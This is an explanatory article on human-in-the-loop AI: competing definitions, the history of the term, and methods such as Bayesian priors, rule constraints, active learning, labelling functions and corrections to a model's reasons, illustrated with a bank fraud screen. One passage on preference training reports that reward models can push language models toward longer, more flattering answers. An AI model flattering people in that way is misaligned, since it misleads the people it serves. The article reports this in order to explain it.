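# Human-in-the-loop AI systems: how operators supply prior knowledge and determine outputs

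## What does it mean to put a human in the loop of an AI system?

In a human-in-the-loop AI system, a person does part of the work that produces the result. The person may supply knowledge that the machine's data do not contain, decide what happens to the result the machine proposes, or both. Engineers studied people's place in control loops decades before the phrase became common in AI. Lawyers, software companies and campaigners against autonomous weapons have since adopted it to describe different arrangements. Two people can therefore agree that a system has a human in the loop when one means a worker who labelled photographs last year and the other means an officer who must press a button before the system acts.

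### Classifiers, training and probabilities

Much of the discussion concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign a case to a category based on a description of it. Email filters are classifiers (spam or not spam), and so are programs that name the animal in a photograph. A bank might use one to screen 10,000 payments a day, of which 100 (1%) are fraudulent. The classifier receives a few facts about each payment, such as the amount, the hour, the payee's country and whether the customer has paid this payee before. It returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the payment is fraudulent.

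The bank's engineers train a model to turn those facts into that number, rather than writing the formula by hand. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the engineers run the model on old payments already labeled "fraud" or "honest", compare its probabilities with the labels, and let a program adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. In operation, also called inference or runtime, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model computes probabilities for new payments that have no label yet. A person can have a role in either phase, but the two roles have little in common. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of how companies and officials use the term "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who meets the term to ask first which phase it refers to.

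To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a cut-off, say 0.5, above which the bank blocks the payment. The model will block some fraud and miss some, and it will also block some honest customers. The share of correct answers is a poor measure of how well it does. A model that gave every payment a probability of zero would be right 9,900 times out of 10,000, or 99% of the time, but would stop no fraud.

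The model's probabilities should also match how often fraud actually occurs. If the model gives each of 50 payments a 70% probability of being fraudulent, about 35 of them should turn out to be fraudulent. Statisticians call such probabilities calibrated, but training does not guarantee calibration.

### Two powers for the operator

*A design of human-like robust AI machines in object identification* (Hu and Dong, 2021) begins with a photograph for which an image classifier's confidence score proved badly misleading. The classifier correctly identified the animal as a panda, with 57.7% confidence. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise computed to mislead the classifier, which then identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Anyone who looks at the altered picture still sees a panda, so a person with no special training could have corrected the error.

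Hu and Dong attribute the failure to a lack of common sense, and they want machines to share the robustness that people show in such cases. Part of their remedy is a human in the loop, which they define as a setting at which a human operator can "insert a priori into an AI machine" and "determine the output of the machine". *A priori* here means prior knowledge, what the operator knows independently of the data the model learns from. By "setting" they mean a physical place for a person inside a feedback loop. The operator may be the modeller who builds the machine, someone who uses it, or a group.

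In one round of the panda case, the operator might tell the machine, in ordinary language, that the shape of the eyes most distinguishes a panda. The machine turns the sentence into a structured form it can compute with, generates new data, extracts knowledge from that data, and decides by comparing meanings, so it can give a reason with its label. The result is the machine output, which Hu and Dong treat only as a reference for the operator. The operator examines it, changes it where necessary and issues the final output, which is the one that takes effect. At the bank, "fraud, 0.70" would be a machine output, and the operator's decision to block or allow the payment would be the final output.

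The task is harder with cropped pictures. From a crop that shows one ear and one eye, the operator can still recognise the panda and pass that reasoning to the machine for further training. Another crop shows too little for the operator to identify the animal without the original. If the machine correctly named the animal in that crop and gave a meaningful reason, it would have surpassed the operator who taught it.

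Hu and Dong expect each round to leave the pair at least as capable as before, and write this as

HAI(t+1) = HI(t) ∪ AI(t) ≥ HAI(t)

where HI(t) and AI(t) stand for human and artificial intelligence at round t, HAI for the "hybrid-augmented intelligence" that combines them, and ∪ for the union of two sets. The inequality carries all the optimism. Adding to a set never makes it smaller, but an operator who supplies a false rule adds to what the machine contains and makes it worse at its job. Hu and Dong see the difficulty. They answer that the formula holds statistically, over whole populations, provided that human knowledge keeps improving, which is little comfort to a bank with one mistaken analyst. They also built no machine and ran no experiment, and they list the lack of methods and algorithms among the limitations of the design.

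The operator need not exercise both powers all the time. Hu and Dong hold that machines of this kind need a human in training but perhaps not in use. After training, the operator can let the machine run with

final output = machine output

while the knowledge it extracts in one round serves as its prior knowledge in the next. They have fast processes in mind, which leave no time for a person to step in. Sometimes the feedback goes as well, and what remains is a static model. This sits awkwardly with another passage of the same paper, in which they stress that humans should make the final decision so that the machines can serve good ends. One could reconcile the two by saying that an operator who lets every machine output stand has determined them all in advance, but then "determine" has come to mean very little.

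### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, consider only the operation of a system, not its training. They distinguish two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no output can take effect without their contribution. The person is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the system produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

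The line falls between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. The step from 5 to 6 is one more increment of machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux treat it as a change of kind. If the person falls asleep, the computer carries out none of its suggestions at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

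A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if the person gives it routinely. A watcher who sees nothing wrong and leaves a running process alone has made no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux think the watching still matters, because the watcher would have stopped a defective output, and for this sort of reason they class the human oversight that European law requires as a role on the loop. When the watcher does step in, that output depends on a human as fully as it would at a gate, but all the other outputs needed no human.

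People on the loop can act at different times:

- **Synchronous:** a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene before an output takes effect. The length of the delay is beside the point. If the system holds a day's decisions for review and sends them out the next morning, the review still counts as synchronous.
- **Asynchronous:** a person goes through the logs daily or weekly, too late for the decisions recorded there, and corrects what the system will do in future, for instance by adjusting parameters or ordering retraining.
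- **Anticipatory:** a person sets limits in advance and does not watch in real time. Since every design choice limits what a system can later do, Baum and Laux add conditions. The limits must apply to a live process in a particular setting, and the person must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit is ordinary design.

One driver can hold several of these roles at once, so whether a car has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux describe an autonomous car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its route around traffic, but the driver can overrule it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than anyone could react, so the driver cannot check that decision in real time. The driver still has anticipatory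 control if they can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range fixed by law.

The person's causal position also doesn't settle how they arrive at a judgment. A judge who reads a computed risk score before sentencing can weigh it against the law and the facts of the case, and could have formed a view without it. Baum and Laux call this pairing complementary. They call a pairing hybrid when the person could not form the same judgment without the machine, as when a surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display that marks the boundaries of tissue. Both the judge and the surgeon are gates, but the judge has more to check the machine against. People on the loop can gradually lose that independence. A clinician who supervises an intensive-care warning system may come to see danger in the patterns the model picks out, and then correct the model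 with ideas that came from it.

The two definitions classify some of the systems the bank could use differently. Suppose fraud analysts spend months putting their rules into the model, which then blocks payments without anyone being able to intervene. During training, the analysts did the work that Hu and Dong consider necessary, and the final output now equals the machine output. For Baum and Laux, there is no human in this loop. Or suppose the bank buys a finished model that accepts no instruction, and a clerk has to confirm every block before it takes effect. This meets Baum and Laux's condition even if the clerk confirms everything unread, because no block takes effect without him. It fails Hu and Dong's because he cannot insert prior knowledge. A bank could also let the model block payments at once while an analyst who helped train it can lift any block. That analyst has both of the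 powers Hu and Dong require, but Baum and Laux would still classify him as on the loop.

Moreover, the clerk reviews only the payments that the model would block. The rest, which are most of the 10,000, go out without any human input, including any fraudulent ones.

Baum and Laux say they are proposing a definition and have not surveyed how people use the term, so their definition does not refute Hu and Dong's. Theirs is more useful for a system in operation because applying it requires only a description of the process, but it leaves out everything the analysts taught the model before the first payment arrived.

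### Where the phrase comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the broad meaning of "human in the loop" to the phrase's history in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

The aviation use belongs to a wider field, supervisory control, in which people direct a machine through a computer that handles part of the task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed supervisory control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The loop was a literal circuit in which sensors reported the vehicle's state to a controller, the controller sent instructions to motors, the motors changed the state, and the sensors reported again. An engineer can extend that circuit to run through a person. Aerospace writers still use the term strictly. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI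 Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes a human-in-the-loop system as one that takes no action without human approval. This is very nearly Baum and Laux's gate, and it suits decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a trajectory.

Military planners and their critics distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". In its *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 document on unmanned aircraft, the U.S. Air Force expected humans to move increasingly from the first role to the second, where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command, those that a human can override, and those that act with no human input. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. Whether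 a weapon needs a human command can depend on its settings or on policy. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, under test on the border with the North in 2010, could not fire without a human command, yet an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that are capable of full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy keep semi-autonomous. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the U.S. military has no requirement for a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one.

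In machine learning, the human in the loop is mostly a teacher. The simplest case in Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) is that of workers who label training data. People who mark emails as spam are also in the loop, because their combined clicks help improve the filter. The filter is an example of active learning, in which the system selects cases for people to label. Rahwan also describes a closer partnership on a crisis line, where a classifier sorts callers' messages and shows the results to a counsellor during the conversation.

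These meanings now apply to the same person. Mitchell and colleagues discuss AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. An agent's user has to prevent accidents, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as an officer does, while the record of those choices may be used to train the next model.

Wilson and colleagues think the loop metaphor should have been kept to robotics. In a control loop, the instruction travels back to where the information came from. A system that decides on loans or benefits draws on many sources, and its decisions do not routinely return to them. They also note that a colleague who says "keep me in the loop" is asking to be informed and is not expected to act. A company that advertises a human in the loop can therefore suggest that the person has control when they are only given information. Wilson and colleagues accept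 that AI has one real loop, the learning process in which people's corrections improve the model, but they say it is not built for oversight and is nowhere near ready for use where the consequences are serious. They seem right that it is not built for oversight, but their claim about readiness may be too sweeping, since a bank that retrained its model every month on its analysts' verdicts would have a return path, though a slow one.

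### AI in the loop

Another complaint is that "human-in-the-loop" is often applied to systems in which the human makes the decisions. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) compares a video recommender with a medical assistant. Users and moderators can correct the recommender, but it treats their corrections as further input and still selects what to show. When a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes, the medical assistant suggests that she reconsider. She may keep the prescription because acute pain comes first, or change it because the patient never mentioned the diabetes. Either way the decision is hers, and she could treat the patient without the software. Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the recommender and call the medical system "AI-in-the-loop".

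Natarajan and colleagues classify systems differently from Baum and Laux. For Baum and Laux, a judge who uses a risk score is a human in the loop, because no sentence can be passed without a judge. By Natarajan and colleagues' criterion, the same courtroom has an AI in the loop, because the judge is in charge and courts passed sentences long before risk scores existed. Baum and Laux's test is whether the output would stop without the human, while Natarajan and colleagues look at who has the authority to decide, one sign of which is whether the work could continue without the machine.

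The choice of label affects how to measure performance. When the machine decides, its accuracy is a fair summary of performance, and the main concern about the people involved is whether their advice is credible, since an adversary could feed the system falsehoods. When the human decides, the machine's accuracy is only one part of performance, so designers also have to compare results with and without the AI and check whether the user can understand its output. Natarajan and colleagues add that one kind of system can be part of the other. For example, checking for drug interactions is a well-defined task that suits automation, but it is part of general diagnosis, which does not suit automation.

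They put fraud detection on the human-in-the-loop side, because the AI flags suspicious transactions and humans confirm them, and investment advice on the other side. The bank fits the human-in-the-loop description as long as the model chooses which payments people review. If an analyst instead followed up suspicious customers on her own initiative and used the model's probability as one clue among several, the same model would be an AI in her loop. The bank would then learn little from the model's accuracy and would have to compare how much fraud she stops with and without the model.

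## How can an operator put knowledge into a model during training?

Hu and Dong's operator tells the machine that the shape of the eyes most distinguishes a panda. A training program only adjusts parameters to make a number smaller, so someone has to turn this knowledge into a quantity that affects the adjustment. Doing so helps most when data are scarce. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* that a learner already given a piece of knowledge need not infer it from examples.

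The bank's analysts could supply an expected rate of fraud, a rule, labels for single payments, rules of thumb that label payments in bulk, or corrections to the model's reasons. The analysts will sometimes be wrong, and whether later data can correct the mistake depends largely on the form they choose.

### An expected rate

Suppose the bank takes on a new type of merchant, online ticket resellers. An analyst expects 2% of their payments to be fraudulent, based on similar merchants. Of the first 20 payments, 3 are fraudulent, which is 15%. Neither figure is very reliable on its own, because the analyst has never dealt with this type of merchant and 20 payments are very few.

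Bayesian statistics combines the two. The analyst's expectation becomes a prior distribution, which gives every possible rate a plausibility before any data arrive. For a rate, statisticians often use the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). It works like a memory of a fraudulent payments and b honest ones, so Beta(2, 98) stands for an expected rate of 2% with the weight of 100 payments behind it. After k frauds in n new payments, the average becomes

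(a + k) / (a + b + n)

For 3 frauds in 20 payments, the estimate is (2 + 3)/(100 + 20), or 4.2%. It stays close to the analyst's figure because her expectation counts as much as 100 payments, and the data contain only 20.

If she is right about the 2%, the prior has kept the bank from overreacting to three frauds. But the true rate could instead be 15%.

| Prior | Payments seen | Frauds | Rate in the data alone | Estimate |
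|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 98) | 20 | 3 | 15% | 4.2% |
| Beta(2, 98) | 200 | 30 | 15% | 10.7% |
| Beta(20, 980) | 20 | 3 | 15% | 2.3% |
| Beta(20, 980) | 200 | 30 | 15% | 4.2% |

Beta(20, 980) also has an average of 2%, but it represents an analyst who holds the same opinion with ten times the confidence. After 200 payments, her estimate has moved only as far as her colleague's had after 20. If 15% of payments continue to be fraudulent, the estimate reaches 10% after 160 payments under the modest prior and after 1,600 under the confident one. The data eventually outweigh either prior, but the bank may lose a good deal of money before then.

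There is an exact version of this trade-off for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The operator gives a best guess for each weight, along with a standard deviation τ to express how unsure she is. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, work out when this beats having no prior at all. If the guess is off by δ, the noise in the data has standard deviation σ, and the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the prior lowers the average squared error as long as

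n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

where n is the number of cases. Take σ = 1 and a guess that is off by 0.5. An operator who states an uncertainty of 0.1 helps for the first 4 cases and does harm after that. With a stated uncertainty of 0.3 she helps for the first 14, and with 0.36 she never does harm on average. So she can be wrong by about 1.4 times the uncertainty she admits to, and the model will still be no worse for her advice.

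Getting such numbers from experts is slow, and experts are often overconfident, so statisticians have begun to ask language models instead. Zou and Liu gave a model the names of the features and asked it for a best guess, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each weight. They compared the results with those of the strongest standard methods, which start from the assumption that every weight is zero. On 18 outside problems with 20 training cases each, the language model's guesses reduced the error on six by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions were unrelated to how the data were generated. Zou and Liu used a small, cheap model for all 18 problems, so a stronger one might do better.

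The guesses are more than remembered data. Zou and Liu also tested them on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen in training. The error was 5.8% lower than with the best standard method when there were 20 sales and 2.2% lower with 50, but the advantage had gone by 100. The model's stated uncertainties were much less useful. Ranges that should have contained 95% of the true weights contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of them. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) similarly reports that many of the moderately informative priors that models suggested were too confident and agreed poorly with the data, which is the same problem as with Beta(20, 980). Zou and Liu tested a sensible remedy that keeps the language model's guess but lets the data determine how much it counts. When they made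 the true weights random, so that the guesses were bound to be wrong, this cut the harm to about a quarter.

The average of 20 guesses was no more accurate than a single guess, and the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, reworded requests and models from two companies. A bank that treated 20 such guesses as the opinions of independent experts would turn Beta(2, 98) into Beta(40, 1960) without any new information.

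### A rule for the model to obey

An analyst often knows which way a factor affects the risk of fraud but not the fraud rate itself. For example, she may be sure that, other things being equal, a first payment to a payee is at least as likely to be fraudulent as a repeat payment. Engineers can build this knowledge into three parts of the model.

- **The features:** they decide what the model receives. They can add a column that records whether the payee is new, or delete one that the analyst considers irrelevant.
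- **The architecture:** they restrict the formula so that it cannot break the rule. In a weighted sum, they allow only weights of zero or more on "new payee".
- **The loss:** this is the number that training tries to reduce, normally a measure of error. They add a penalty for breaking the rule, such as λ · max(0, p_repeat − p_first)², where the two p's are the model's probabilities for otherwise identical payments and λ sets how much the rule matters.

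If the model gives the repeat payment a probability of 0.30 and the first payment 0.20, it breaks the rule by 0.10, and with λ = 10 the penalty is 0.1. If the probabilities are in the right order, the penalty is zero.

Natarajan and colleagues trace rules of this kind to John McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959. They describe later methods that accept advice as Horn clauses, which are if–then rules with a single conclusion, such as "if the payee is new and the amount is unusually large, then the payment is suspicious." These methods translate each clause into the terms of their own model and use it as a constraint during learning. When the model is a diagram of which facts influence which others, an expert draws a first version and training refines it using data.

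A rule is most valuable when the data are consistently misleading, because more data of the same kind will not help. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to prioritise pneumonia patients by their risk of readmission to hospital. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk, because the asthmatic patients in the records had received better care from the start. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, but a doctor could easily have supplied a rule that asthma does not lower the risk.

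The same strength makes a mistaken rule hard to get rid of. Suppose criminals begin to take over the accounts of established payees, so that repeat payments become the riskier kind. A model can't learn this, however many frauds it processes, if its architecture rules out the pattern or its data lacks the relevant column. If the rule is instead a penalty in the loss, as in the example above, training will break it when doing so reduces the error by more than the penalty. Ross and colleagues chose penalties over hard constraints because human annotations can be imprecise. Natarajan and colleagues want the system to model how credible its advisers are, to guard against deliberately false advice.

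Zou and Liu tested whether a language model could supply priors, not rules, but some of their results are relevant to rules because a prior also contains a direction. They made up three problems from known formulas, for pressure loss in a pipe, particles settling in a fluid and the costs of a firm. Without seeing the formulas, the language model got the direction of every relevant variable right and gave every irrelevant one exactly zero, though the sizes were inaccurate. On six real datasets, however, the directions matched the data for only 50% to 88% of the weights, and random guessing would match about 50%.

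Some of that gap probably comes from a mistake that a human expert could also make. The language models tended to report how a feature relates to the outcome on its own, while a regression weight measures the feature's effect with the others held fixed. For example, large payments may be riskier overall only because many of them go to new payees. In that case, once the model accounts for whether the payee is new, the right weight on payment size could be zero or even negative. On these results, a language model's rules about the direction of a feature's effect belong in a penalty, where data can override them, rather than in the architecture.

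### Labels, and which cases to ask about

Most operators supply knowledge by labelling cases. This is slow at the bank, where about one payment in 100 is fraudulent and an analyst could spend a morning labelling honest ones. Active learning is meant to make better use of her time by choosing which cases she sees.

The usual choice is the case about which the model is least certain, and the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

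H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for category i, and the sum runs over all categories. With natural logarithms, a payment with a fraud probability of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.10, one at 0.90 has 0.33, and one at 0.45 has 0.69, almost the maximum for two categories. The analyst therefore gets the payment at 0.45. *Multilingual Hope Speech Detection* (2025) follows the standard routine of training the model, computing the entropy of every remaining case, adding the 20 cases with the highest entropy to the training set with their labels, and training again. Margin sampling, a similar rule, picks the case with the smallest gap between the two most probable categories. With two categories, both rules pick the case whose probability is nearest to 0.5.

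*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025) proves that an upper bound on the model's uncertainty falls faster under active learning than under random choice. But lower uncertainty is not the same as higher accuracy, and the measured gains are often small. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random choice reached 61.9% accuracy once the labelling budget was spent, while several active strategies reached about 63% to 64%.

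Sometimes active learning brings no gain. *probly* (2026) reports tests of many ways to measure a model's uncertainty. On data in tables, like the bank's, most failed to beat random choice, and none beat plain margin sampling with an ordinary model. On a set of small photographs, the more elaborate methods did better, and combinations of several models clearly beat plain margin sampling. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) covers predictions about materials unlike those in the training data. In some of its tests, random choice did as well as or better than picking the most uncertain case. In others, the apparent advantage of active learning was within the error bars.

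The 2026 review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* lists three conditions under which active learning may do no better than chance, and all three could apply to the bank.

- **Cold start:** a model that has seen only a few labels produces poor probabilities, so their entropy is a poor guide. In *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026), a study of fruit-picking robots, active learning was generally ahead of random choice once the starting set had grown to 30 or 50 labels.
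- **Large batches:** if the analyst labels 500 payments before the next round of training, the 500 most uncertain may be near-copies of one another.
- **Distribution shift:** when a new kind of fraud appears, the model may give it a probability of 0.01. Its entropy is then 0.06, and the analyst never sees it. The rule finds cases on which the model is unsure and misses those on which it is confidently wrong.

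A random sample would occasionally catch that new fraud, which is a good reason to spend part of the labelling budget on one. The bank also needs random samples to find out whether active learning is helping. One sample is not enough for that comparison, because the review cites differences of up to 13% between studies in how well random selection did on the same dataset with the same settings.

The model learns from a wrong label as if it were correct. Active learning probably makes wrong labels more common, since it sends the analyst the payments that are hardest to judge. Natarajan and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that people like to work as efficient labelling machines. An analyst who knows why a payment is suspicious can only label it "fraud", without giving the reason.

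Language models now do much of this labelling. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) cites a finding by Gilardi and colleagues that ChatGPT's labels were as good as or better than those of paid online workers on several tasks. The quality depends heavily on the task. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, labelled social media posts, and people checked a sample. When identifying posts about suicidal thoughts, it agreed with them 88.8% of the time but missed 29 of the 65 relevant posts. On the second task, it found nearly all the relevant posts, but more than 70% of those it flagged were false alarms. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for the first task and 0.22 for the second.

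Nobody would have known this without the human labels. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes a division of work that takes this into account. A language model reviews the candidate labels, which a person would once have done, and people build the reference set used to evaluate the finished system. The operator's knowledge then goes mainly into that reference set.

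For language models, the label is often a preference. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The engineers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. People can therefore teach qualities they would struggle to define, such as tact. But a preference, like any label, doesn't include the reason for it. If the people who compare answers tend to like long or flattering ones, the reward model will give such answers high scores, and training will make the language model's answers longer and more flattering. Developers also have language models compare answers, in which case people supply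 the principles for the comparison but few of the labels.

### Rules of thumb that vote

A labelling function keeps the reason that a label throws away. It is a short program that looks at a case and returns a label or abstains. The bank's analysts might write three:

- If other banks have reported the payee's account, vote "fraud".
- If the customer has paid this payee before, vote "honest".
- If the payment went out during working hours, vote "honest".

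None of these would do as a fraud screen, but they can label a million old payments in minutes, and the bank can train a model on the result. When they disagree, something has to settle the matter. If the rules make their errors independently, the correct weight for a rule with accuracy a is

log(a / (1 − a))

Suppose the first rule is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. The weights are 2.20 for the first and 0.41 for each of the others. A payment to a reported account that the customer has used before, during working hours, gets 2.20 for "fraud" and 0.81 for "honest". The result is "fraud", although a simple majority vote would have given "honest". A rule that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

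The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of fraud, if fraudulent and honest payments were equally likely at the start. But only 1% of the bank's payments are fraudulent, so the odds come to 4 to 99, or about 4%, assuming the rules are equally accurate on both kinds of payment. The analysts therefore have to supply the base rate too.

If nobody has labelled the payments, the rules' accuracies are unknown. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented a system that estimates them from how often the rules agree with each other. In the example, the 90% rule would agree with each 60% rule on 58% of the payments where both vote, while the two 60% rules would agree with each other on 52%. The rule that agrees most with the rest is probably the most accurate. Snorkel fits a statistical model to all these agreements, gives every case a probability instead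 of a firm label, and trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities.

The classifier can correctly classify examples that the rules don't cover. In one application, the classifier had to find statements that a chemical causes a disease. None of the 33 labelling functions labelled a sentence about myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, that appeared as weakness after a dose of magnesium. The trained network classified the sentence correctly because it had learned other features that tend to occur with the patterns in the rules.

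Ratner and colleagues also tested whether specialists could use the system. They invited 15 researchers, mostly from biomedical fields and with little or no experience of Snorkel, to a two-day workshop. On the first day the researchers had seven hours of teaching and practice, including two and a half hours to write labelling functions to find mentions of married couples in news articles. One researcher declined to write any. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues paid online workers to label examples by hand and divided the labels into 15 sets of about 2,500, the number a person could produce in seven hours at ten seconds a label.

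The study scored the resulting models by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers' models averaged 30.4, and the models trained on hand labels averaged 20.9. Eight researchers matched or beat the hand-labelled models. The best researcher's model scored 48.7, 19.2 points above the best hand-labelled model, and the worst scored 12.0. This was a good result for newcomers, but the system's developers taught the course. The researchers also did no hand labelling, so the study compares specialists who write rules with online workers who label.

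A single bad rule does little damage, because it will disagree with the others and get a low weight, but writing the same bad rule several times is far worse. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten rules. Five are right 99% of the time and independent of one another, and the other five are right half the time and always vote alike. A method that assumes all ten are independent rates the five identical rules 100% accurate and the good rules 50% accurate. Snorkel therefore looks for correlated rules and allows for the correlation. The operator can also help by basing rules on different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026) uses such rules to find wrong reference answers in tests of programs that translate questions into database queries. Rules from different categories of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.08, and removing any one category made the error detection worse.

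By 2023, there was doubt about whether labelling functions were worth the effort, because Zhu and colleagues had found that 50 correct labels could do as well as a full set of them on many standard test sets. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Stronger Than You Think* that fewer than 200 labels were enough on most of the older test sets, but argued that those tasks were too easy. Harder tasks needed far more labels. In one, which involved sorting customers' questions to an online bank into 77 categories, it took over 1,000 hand labels to match 209 keyword rules.

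The quality of the rules mattered a great deal. For a task on chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues revised an existing set of rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. The revised rules covered fewer cases, 81% instead of 86%, but were right on 63% of them instead of 55%. The number of hand labels needed to match the rules doubled, from about 800 to 1,600.

Weighting the rules' votes mattered less. On the same task, with 100 correct labels added, a model trained on simple majority votes scored 62.5%, one trained on Snorkel's weighted votes 61.7%, and one trained on the 100 labels alone 50.4%. Ratner and colleagues had explained in 2017 that weights help when most cases get a moderate number of votes. If most get only one or two, the rules rarely conflict, and if most get a great many, the majority is nearly always right.

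Language models now help to write the rules. In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the operator builds a rule from groups of phrases, without writing code. To label "I do not agree with Smith being president", she puts "agree with" in a group of supportive phrases and "not" in a group of negations, and specifies that a negation followed by support means "against". The system then picks out sentences that need her attention, including those on which the rules disagree most (measured by the entropy of their votes) and those on which every rule abstains. A language model suggests a label for each sentence, with reasons, and proposes new phrases and rules.

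Li and colleagues divided 36 people into four groups of nine. On 10,000 tweets, the groups with the new system reached 85% accuracy much sooner than those that used Snorkel or labelled by hand. The group that had kept its rules from an earlier task on restaurant reviews improved fastest. In a separate test with 18 people, accuracy rose when the system selected the sentences and rose again when the language model made suggestions. The study provides less evidence about whether the operator is still necessary. On the 370 restaurant reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone was about as accurate as people with the full system and slightly quicker, and by 2026 that model was years out of date.

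### Corrections to the model's reasons

Suppose the bank's staff used to enter confirmed frauds through a separate form, which stored the currency as "eur" instead of "EUR". A model trained on those records could identify nearly every old fraud by the lower-case letters but be useless on live payments. More labels from the same archive would not help, because the labels are already correct. The analyst needs a way to indicate that a prediction is correct but based on an irrelevant detail.

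Ross and colleagues showed how to do this for any model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. They take the gradient as the model's reason: how much the output would change if a given feature of a given case changed slightly. The operator marks features that should not matter, by setting A_nd to 1 if feature d is irrelevant in case n and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

error on the labels + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

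where x_nd is the value of the feature, ŷ_nk is the model's probability for category k, and the θᵢ are the parameters. The last term is a common device that keeps parameters small. The middle term is the new one. If the gradient for the currency format is 0.8 and the analyst has marked it, it adds 0.64λ₁ to the loss. An unmarked feature adds nothing, however much the model relies on it.

One test of the method used handwritten digits. In the training images, a grey square in one corner had a shade that gave away the digit, and in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% when there were no squares. The penalty on the squares overcame this problem. The operator may need to mark only a few cases. On a set of small artificial images that either of two rules could classify, marking 50 images,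 0.2% of the total, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included marked images.

When the operator cannot say beforehand which features are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each with a penalty on the features that the earlier ones relied on most. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that rely on different features.

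*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) makes this process interactive. The system picks a case, predicts a label and shows which parts of the case led to it. If the label is wrong, the operator corrects it. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted. The system can use her marks in the penalty, or it can make counterexamples, which are copies of the case with the same label but random values in the marked parts. A model that relies on those parts will get the copies wrong. Counterexamples also work for models without usable gradients.

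On pictures of clothing with misleading patches in the corners, a network trained without corrections scored 97% in training and 48% on the test. One counterexample per training image raised the test score to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as with the penalty. A program made the corrections by marking every misleading patch and nothing else.

In the more realistic experiment, the researchers photographed discs of sugar beet leaf, some healthy and some from plants with a fungal leaf disease, on nutrient jelly. A network that used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than the eye can see, reached 99% accuracy, but the explanations showed that it identified the infected samples by the jelly. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers made masks that covered everything except the leaf. After retraining,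 the network based its predictions on the leaf, often on the disease spots, and its accuracy fell to 95%.

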